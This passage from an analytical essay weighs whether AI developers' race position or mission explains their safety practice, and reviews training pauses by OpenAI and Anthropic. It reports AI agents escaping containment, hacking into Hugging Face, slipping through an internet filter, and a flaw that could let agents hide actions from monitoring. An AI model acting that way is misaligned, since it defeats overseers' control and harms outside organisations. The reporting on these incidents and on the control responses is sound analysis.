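| xAI | −0.52 | +5.2 |
| DeepSeek | −0.55 | +4.3 |

The firms that gained most in capability also did best on safety. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.88, higher than the correlation between the November levels. This is better evidence than either earlier table that position explains safety practice, because a fixed mission can't produce a change.

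Meta also rebuilt its AI work during this period, which could have changed both scores by improving its models and its safety reports without either improvement causing the other. The basis for the ratings changed too, because the institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use, a new expert joined the panel, and xAI stopped answering the survey.

The order of events might help to separate cause from effect. If position affects practice after a delay, capability in November should predict safety in June. If careful firms tend to become better competitors, safety in November should predict capability in June. These are the rank correlations for the eight firms:

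| | Capability, November 2025 | Capability, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, November 2025 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Safety, June 2026 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

Early safety predicts later capability somewhat better than early capability predicts later safety (0.67 against 0.43). This is only weak evidence that whatever makes a firm careful also helps it compete, because Meta and xAI alone account for two-thirds of the squared differences behind the lower figure. An effect that takes a month also would not show up in grades that are seven months apart.

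### Four ways to produce the same correlation

A firm's position today can't have caused a mission it declared years ago. Position can therefore be a confounder only if it stands in for something older that influenced both the mission and the firm's later practice. Position and practice could be connected in at least three other ways, and testing them requires different comparisons.

| Role of position | Chain of causes | What adjusting for position does to the estimated effect of mission |
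|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for an older cause | Experienced founders choose a safety mission. Experienced founders also build a leading firm, and the lead makes caution affordable. | Corrects it, if the founders' experience affects practice only through the lead |
| Mediator | A safety mission attracts good staff and customers, they put the firm in front, and the lead makes caution affordable. | Distorts it, by removing the part that works through the lead |
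| Consequence | A safety mission makes the firm cautious, caution delays its launches, and the delays lower its rank. | Distorts it, usually by making the effect look too small |
| Fellow effect of wealth | Money buys computing power, which raises the firm's rank. Money also pays for safety staff, who improve its practice. | Doesn't help, and distorts it if the mission also affects rank |

The mediator account is plausible for Anthropic. Its chief executive says that good staff prefer to work for a careful company, and its business customers may prefer one too. If so, Anthropic's mission helped produce its lead, and treating the lead as a rival explanation would understate how much the mission explains.

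The consequence account predicts a negative correlation, with more careful firms ranking lower on capability. The correlations among frontier firms are positive. Caution may still lower a firm's rank, as it does whenever a firm withholds its best model, but other factors must outweigh that effect.

Adjusting for rank is misleading if rank is a consequence of safety practice. Suppose firms with a safety mission usually test for longer, and each extra week of testing lowers a firm's rank. Comparing only firms of equal rank will then tend to pick out mission-led firms that tested for an unusually short time and other firms that tested for an unusually long time, so the two groups will look more alike than they are.

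Wealth causes a similar problem. If both a mission and money can raise a firm's rank, a firm that reached third place without a mission probably needed more money than one that got there with a mission. The firm without a mission can spend some of that money on safety staff, so comparing the two at equal rank favors it.

Adjusting for wealth instead works only for wealth that came before the mission. Later wealth may come partly from the mission, if customers paid for a model because they trusted its maker. Wealth also doesn't explain the ratings very well. Meta and Alibaba are very large companies but scored 1.32 and 0.87 in June, well below Anthropic, and Writer reached a high transparency score with a cheap model. However, testing costs much more than disclosure, so wealth may matter more for testing.

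### How an adjustment can hide a real effect

Suppose a government randomly chooses 50 of 100 new AI firms and gives them a binding safety mission. The two groups start out alike on average, so any large difference that appears later is an effect of the mission. The mission helps firms recruit, so 30 of the 50 that have it become leaders, compared with 10 of the other 50. Leaders test each model for eight weeks and followers test for three, whether or not they have the mission.

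| | Leaders (8 weeks) | Followers (3 weeks) | Average testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with a safety mission | 30 | 20 | 6 weeks |
| Other firms | 10 | 40 | 4 weeks |

The averages are (30 × 8 + 20 × 3) ÷ 50 = 6 and (10 × 8 + 40 × 3) ÷ 50 = 4, so the mission adds two weeks of testing. An analyst who adjusts for position will compare leaders with leaders and followers with followers, find no difference in either group, and conclude that the mission has no effect.

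The report would be wrong about whether giving firms a mission makes them test for longer, because it would have correctly answered only the narrower question of whether a mission changes what a firm does in a given position. Suppose the mission also adds one week of testing in every position. Firms with the mission then average seven weeks, so its full effect is three weeks, but the adjusted comparison finds only one.

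If firms had instead chosen their own missions, and mostly strong firms had chosen safety, the two-week gap would be spurious, as in the earlier eight-firm example. The analyst therefore has to know how firms got their missions.

Among the real firms, some differences in safety ratings remain after adjusting for capability rank. Anthropic was rated far higher than xAI on safety when the two were level in capability. So something about Anthropic affects its safety ratings directly, in addition to any effect its mission may have had on its capability rank.

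### Comparisons that could separate the accounts

The most useful comparison would be between a firm's safety practice in the few weeks before a rival unexpectedly overtakes it and in the few weeks after, since its founders and wealth would hardly change in that time. It has to be unexpected because a firm that sees it coming may change its plans in advance.

A second firm is needed to account for industry-wide changes. Suppose the overtaken firm cuts its testing from 30 days to 22, while a firm whose position didn't change goes from 30 to 27. Three of the eight lost days are probably part of a general trend, which leaves five as the effect of being overtaken.

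The rankings from September 2026 onward could help show whether a developer's rank affects its safety testing. Lee put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on Epoch's index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was tied with Astra for first, according to that day's *Epoch Brief* by Mantell and Stewart. If Anthropic published its testing dates, researchers could check whether it tested Opus 5.5 for less time than Fable 5.1, and whether Google's testing changed in the same weeks. For a fair comparison, the models would need to be of similar size and risk.

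The safety index comes out only about twice a year, which is too rarely to show whether capability rank affects safety practice or the reverse. According to Epoch AI, the second-longest lead on its capability index, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Each edition of the safety index therefore mixes practices from periods when a firm was ahead with practices from periods when it was behind. Dated scores for individual indicators would be more useful than the overall grade.

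Governments can also change a firm's position without its consent, as the US government did when it suspended Fable 5 just after Anthropic had gained the lead. The suspension is a poor test of how rank affects Anthropic's behaviour. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes it to national security concerns about the model's hacking ability, and those concerns could have changed Anthropic's safeguards directly. The effect on OpenAI, which regained the lead, would be a better test if the government hadn't soon limited the release of OpenAI's next model too.

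Other comparisons would test the rest of the chains:

- If wealth buys safety, a firm that raises a lot of money should expand its safety team before its models improve.
- If a mission produces a lead by attracting staff, people who received offers from several firms should say that the mission affected their choice, including in years when the firm was behind.
- If caution costs a firm its position, firms should lose ground after long delays, even when their models were ready as early as their rivals' were.
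- If mission matters directly, practice should change when a firm's leaders abandon or adopt a safety mission while its rank stays the same.

The last comparison needs independent evidence that a firm's mission changed, such as a new charter or a change in who controls the board. Such changes are rare and often coincide with fundraising or staff departures. Unexpected changes in capability rank are much more common, with several at the top of Epoch's index since June 2026, so firms' testing records around those dates are a more promising source of evidence.

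## What leading developers have done with a lead

If a lead lets a developer be cautious without falling behind, we should expect leaders to sometimes give up part of their lead by holding back a finished model or stopping work on the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic have done one or the other at least six times, from quite different positions in the race.

| Case | Firm's position | Trigger | Length | What continued |
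|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | First in text generation | Fear of fake news and spam | Nearly 9 months, in stages | Research, and releases of smaller versions |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | First, by a wide margin | Planned testing | About 6 months | ChatGPT, on an older model |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Behind OpenAI in public scores, perhaps ahead in private | Hacking ability | About 2 months | Sales of weaker Claude models |
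| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Second, about 3 weeks behind | An escape, and signs of "Critical" hacking ability | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Smaller training runs |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | First, about 7 weeks ahead | An agent reached the internet | Up to 11 days | ChatGPT and sales to developers |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | First, then level with OpenAI | No incident | At least 6 weeks | Sales and smaller-scale research |

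### GPT-2 and GPT-4

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user typed. It published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released the second-smallest version in May, the third in August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

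OpenAI's lead shrank while it withheld the full version of GPT-2. In August, two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Salesforce released a slightly larger model in September. By November, withholding GPT-2 protected little. At least one other developer, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, had partly followed OpenAI's example by initially withholding the largest version of a similar model.

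Delaying GPT-2's full release cost OpenAI almost no revenue, because it had no product to sell. OpenAI did lose some goodwill among researchers, many of whom accused it of hype. A year later, it kept GPT-3's weights private altogether and sold access to the model, so withholding the weights also helped its business.

GPT-4 is the better example of a leader taking its time. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023, after what the company called six months of safety research, risk assessment and improvement. More than 50 outside experts tried to provoke unwanted behaviour from it. GPT-4 then spent a year at the top of Epoch's index, so in hindsight OpenAI had a lead of about 19 months when training ended and used seven of them before the launch.

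OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that it had delayed the model's release partly because it was worried about speeding up the race and lowering safety standards. It had asked forecasters what would help, and one of their answers was to wait another six months, but OpenAI released GPT-4 without that further delay.

The wait was also incomplete, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot was running on an early version of GPT-4 five weeks before the official launch. OpenAI was far enough ahead to wait, but its partner was trying to catch Google in search. Rivals did not copy the long testing period, and Google announced Bard in the middle of it.

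### A model for selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software.

Two months later, Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, or turn them into working attacks, which put that ability about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

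A seven-month lead over a trend line doesn't mean a developer is that far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI decided on 7 August that its Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, only four months after Anthropic's announcement. The two firms use different tests, though, so this doesn't show when OpenAI caught up.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards. It had released Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in the two months before that, so it still had new models to sell. Restricting Mythos cost Anthropic what customers would have paid for it during those months, minus the value of the publicity.

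A shortage of computing power could also explain the restriction, because running a very large model for millions of users takes a lot of it. But a shortage would not explain why Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 that made it worse for ordinary customers. Those safeguards suggest that the worry about hacking was real.

OpenAI later similarly limited the first releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The government was involved in the GPT-5.6 release, so Anthropic's example wasn't the only influence.

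### OpenAI stops three times

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 affected a few staff who were using a model built to work on one problem for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, reports that these staff saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused their access and turned the failures into new tests.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped and hacked into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

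On 18 August the largest planned run was still on hold, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and safety work moved to the new systems first.

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". At the usual pace, a two-week delay equals about half a point on Epoch's index, and OpenAI was already 0.8 points behind Anthropic. The extra monitoring is ongoing, but it adds 20% only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. If that were half of the company's computing, the monitoring would add 10% to the total.

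OpenAI was in second place when it paused in August, and Anthropic, in first place, carried on. Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The lead view predicts the reverse, but Anthropic hadn't had OpenAI's accident, and a firm that thinks its containment works has less reason to stop.

By September OpenAI had taken the lead from Anthropic. It had launched GPT-6 Astra, which was about two points, or roughly seven weeks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received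 it three minutes later.

OpenAI ended that training run for good. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and announced the pause on 25 September. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The wider pause therefore lasted at least six days and at most 11. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running throughout.

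During this pause OpenAI also held back a nearly finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The next Astra model in the launch table, GPT-6.2, came out seven weeks later.

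OpenAI had lost its lead by 23 October, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra. The September pause can't account for most of that loss. Even if all research had stopped for those eleven days, OpenAI would have missed about 0.4 points of progress, a fifth of its two-point lead.

The pause did leave lasting changes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out rules under which frontier training has no live internet access and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds. A model also has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

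Anthropic took some similar steps around this time. 北京商报 reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training. But the newspaper links these measures to Anthropic's own accidents. A review of more than 141,000 test runs had found three in which Claude models reached the real internet. Both firms may simply have been reacting to the same kind of failure.

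### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces this part of his announcement.

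*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports several other measures that came with the delay. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to alignment and other projects. It has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable.

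It is hard to say what lead Anthropic thought it had. Amodei wrote only that the decision was recent. If he made it between 9 and 17 November, Anthropic was four months ahead on the public index, but if he made it later, the two firms were level. He also knew about Anthropic's unreleased models, which matter more than released ones for a decision about the next model.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks equals about 1.6 points at the usual pace. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out. The company had gone public 11 days earlier, and its share price had recently dipped below its starting level. The rise may have had other causes, but investors didn't seem to mind the announcement.

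A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and needed its chips for the later stages of training anyway. That is quite possible, because a firm can call any gap between two runs a delay. A second commenter pointed to the staff moves, which a natural gap wouldn't require. A third thought an insider would expose a fake pause. Anthropic also now has outside evaluators with employee-like access, which would make a fake pause harder to hide.

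By early December, apparently no other frontier developer had announced a matching delay. Anthropic and OpenAI did exchange information, however. In November, OpenAI published the record of its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on this measure. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was "responding in kind". This reciprocity required little sacrifice, but firms would need such figures to check a real agreement.

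Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an agreement to limit loss would help but warn that firms could game it. For example, a developer could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would make it score worse at predicting ordinary text than its abilities warrant. Kaplan adds that the measure doesn't count what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

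### How six weeks become two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the delay's effect. Lifland's median estimate is that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The figure is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and not its research. Its staff can still look for better methods, run smaller experiments and improve the models they already have. They lose only the help that the new model would have given them during those six weeks. If the new model would make research 6% faster, working without it for 42 days loses 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed, but this arithmetic shows how delaying a training run by weeks can delay research progress by only days.

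A shorter run can also recover part of the delay. If six more weeks of research let Anthropic reach the same result with 10% less computing, a run that would have taken 90 days takes 81, so it starts 42 days late but finishes only 33 days late.

A shorter wait can have a larger effect if the firm repeats it. Lifland estimates that the 14-day rule, applied to every new model, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the same rule would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. Here too, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

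In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capability. Even if each wait held everything up for the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days. Anthropic also proposes a law under which waits would start at 60 to 90 days, longer than the wait it asks of itself.

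These estimates measure how much later the danger arrives, while Anthropic's stated aim was to be better prepared when training starts. Six weeks could be enough to close a security hole even if it barely delays anything else. The estimate could also be too low if pretraining has become more important. Larsen and colleagues describe a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining over the past year or so, and delaying the fastest-improving part of the work should push the danger back further. But I don't see how the estimate could rise from two or three days to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing might provide.

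### Accidents, politics and chips

Each of these decisions may have had a reason other than caution. OpenAI's pauses followed containment failures, and a firm whose agents have just broken into another company has to stop whether it is ahead or behind. Reuters reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Each of them could sue. METR and Redwood Research, two outside evaluators, also found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. These security failures and the legal risk explain the timing of the August and September pauses better than OpenAI's position in the race does. They don't explain Anthropic's delay in November, unless its managers were still thinking about the summer's accidents.

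Anthropic gave security and alignment as its reasons for the delay. Security is partly a selfish reason, because a thief who copies the weights takes the firm's lead as well as a dangerous model. A leader has more to lose from such a theft than a follower, so position could make a firm careful even if it cared only about profit.

The developers may also have been responding to the government, since a firm that expects officials to step in may prefer to stop on its own terms. In June the government had taken Claude Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, longer than either of OpenAI's training pauses. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump, and Amodei announced his company's delay in an essay proposing legislation. However, OpenAI didn't choose the date of the September escape, and it had ended the affected run before the meeting.

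OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September. Pausing a training run frees chips for customers, but OpenAI also added monitoring that uses more chips, so saving them was probably not its only motive.

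Publicity is most plausible as a motive for Anthropic's delay, since the company had new shareholders and a reputation for care to maintain. It is an unlikely motive for OpenAI's pauses, because explaining them meant admitting embarrassing failures. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic is sometimes forced to act in ways that aren't obvious from outside, and the same is surely true of OpenAI.

### Restraint between level rivals

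Neither firm had much of a lead in the second half of 2026. In the race model, firms that are exactly level drop all precautions, yet both firms held back.

Part of the puzzle disappears once the lengths are compared. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader in that model can spend up to twice its lead on precautions, so even a narrow lead leaves room for a short pause. OpenAI's 11 days in September were well within the limit for a lead of seven weeks. Anthropic's six weeks would fit if its managers believed they were at least three weeks ahead. The firms also kept most of whatever lead they had:

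| Case | Lead | Time spent | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 19 months, with hindsight | 7 months | 37% |
| Mythos Preview | 7 months ahead of trend in exploiting flaws | 2 months | 29% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | 52 days | Up to 11 days | Up to 21% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 4.3 months, if it decided before 17 November | 6 weeks | 32% |

These leads are measured differently, so the similar percentages may be a coincidence. The table omits OpenAI's August pause because OpenAI had no lead. The simple model does not explain why OpenAI paused without one.

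A better explanation for August is that the danger had changed. The model holds the risk of skipping precautions fixed, but after the July escape, carrying on without better containment could have damaged OpenAI long before anyone won the race. Amodei, in his September essay, also dated his change of mind to the summer, when he thought AI had begun to advance drastically faster. Two firms that are level in the race can both slow down if they become more frightened at the same time.

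They may also have expected some restraint in return. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that Pachocki called for an industry slowdown in early September, and Siddiqui reports that Altman discussed a joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting that month. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about 25 days, so Anthropic could delay a run for six weeks in November and fall behind by less than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post made roughly this argument. But nobody has published evidence of an understanding between the firms, and Anthropic's refusal to slow down in August is evidence against one.

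OpenAI's change over time is perhaps stronger evidence than any single pause. It tested GPT-4o less than GPT-4, and its lead had shrunk by then, as we would expect if a developer's position in the race explained its safety practice. But in 2026 OpenAI became more cautious again, although it had not regained its lead. Something else must have outweighed its position by then, most likely the greater danger of its newer models.

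### Where the followers' pauses are

Few comparable delays by followers are public. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, Meta also disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during tests. Meta apparently announced no pause in training, and Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers don't seem to have announced one either.

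Open-weight models are a partial exception, because OpenAI came to them late. In July 2025 it postponed its first such model in years to run more safety tests, and released it about three weeks later. By then DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had all published strong open models, so waiting let its competitors strengthen their position. But OpenAI was still at or near the front overall, and it could be late without losing much because open models brought it little revenue.

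The other firms' silence about pauses is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. A follower's model may not be capable enough to trigger a pause under the firm's own rules. Hardly anyone notices when the sixth-ranked firm launches a month late, and the firm has no reason to publicize the delay. A developer with poor monitoring may also never discover that an agent has escaped. That would be a sign of less care, but outsiders can't distinguish this case from the other two.

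Still, the two firms that held back in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, were the top two of the eight ranked earlier. If two of the eight had paused at random, the chance of their being the top two would have been one in 28. But they are also the only two with any claim to a founding safety mission, so mission could explain the pattern as well as position does. Google DeepMind could provide a test, because it has no such mission and in November had the strongest model outside those two firms. If it took a clear lead and then used weeks of it for safety work, position would be the likelier cause.
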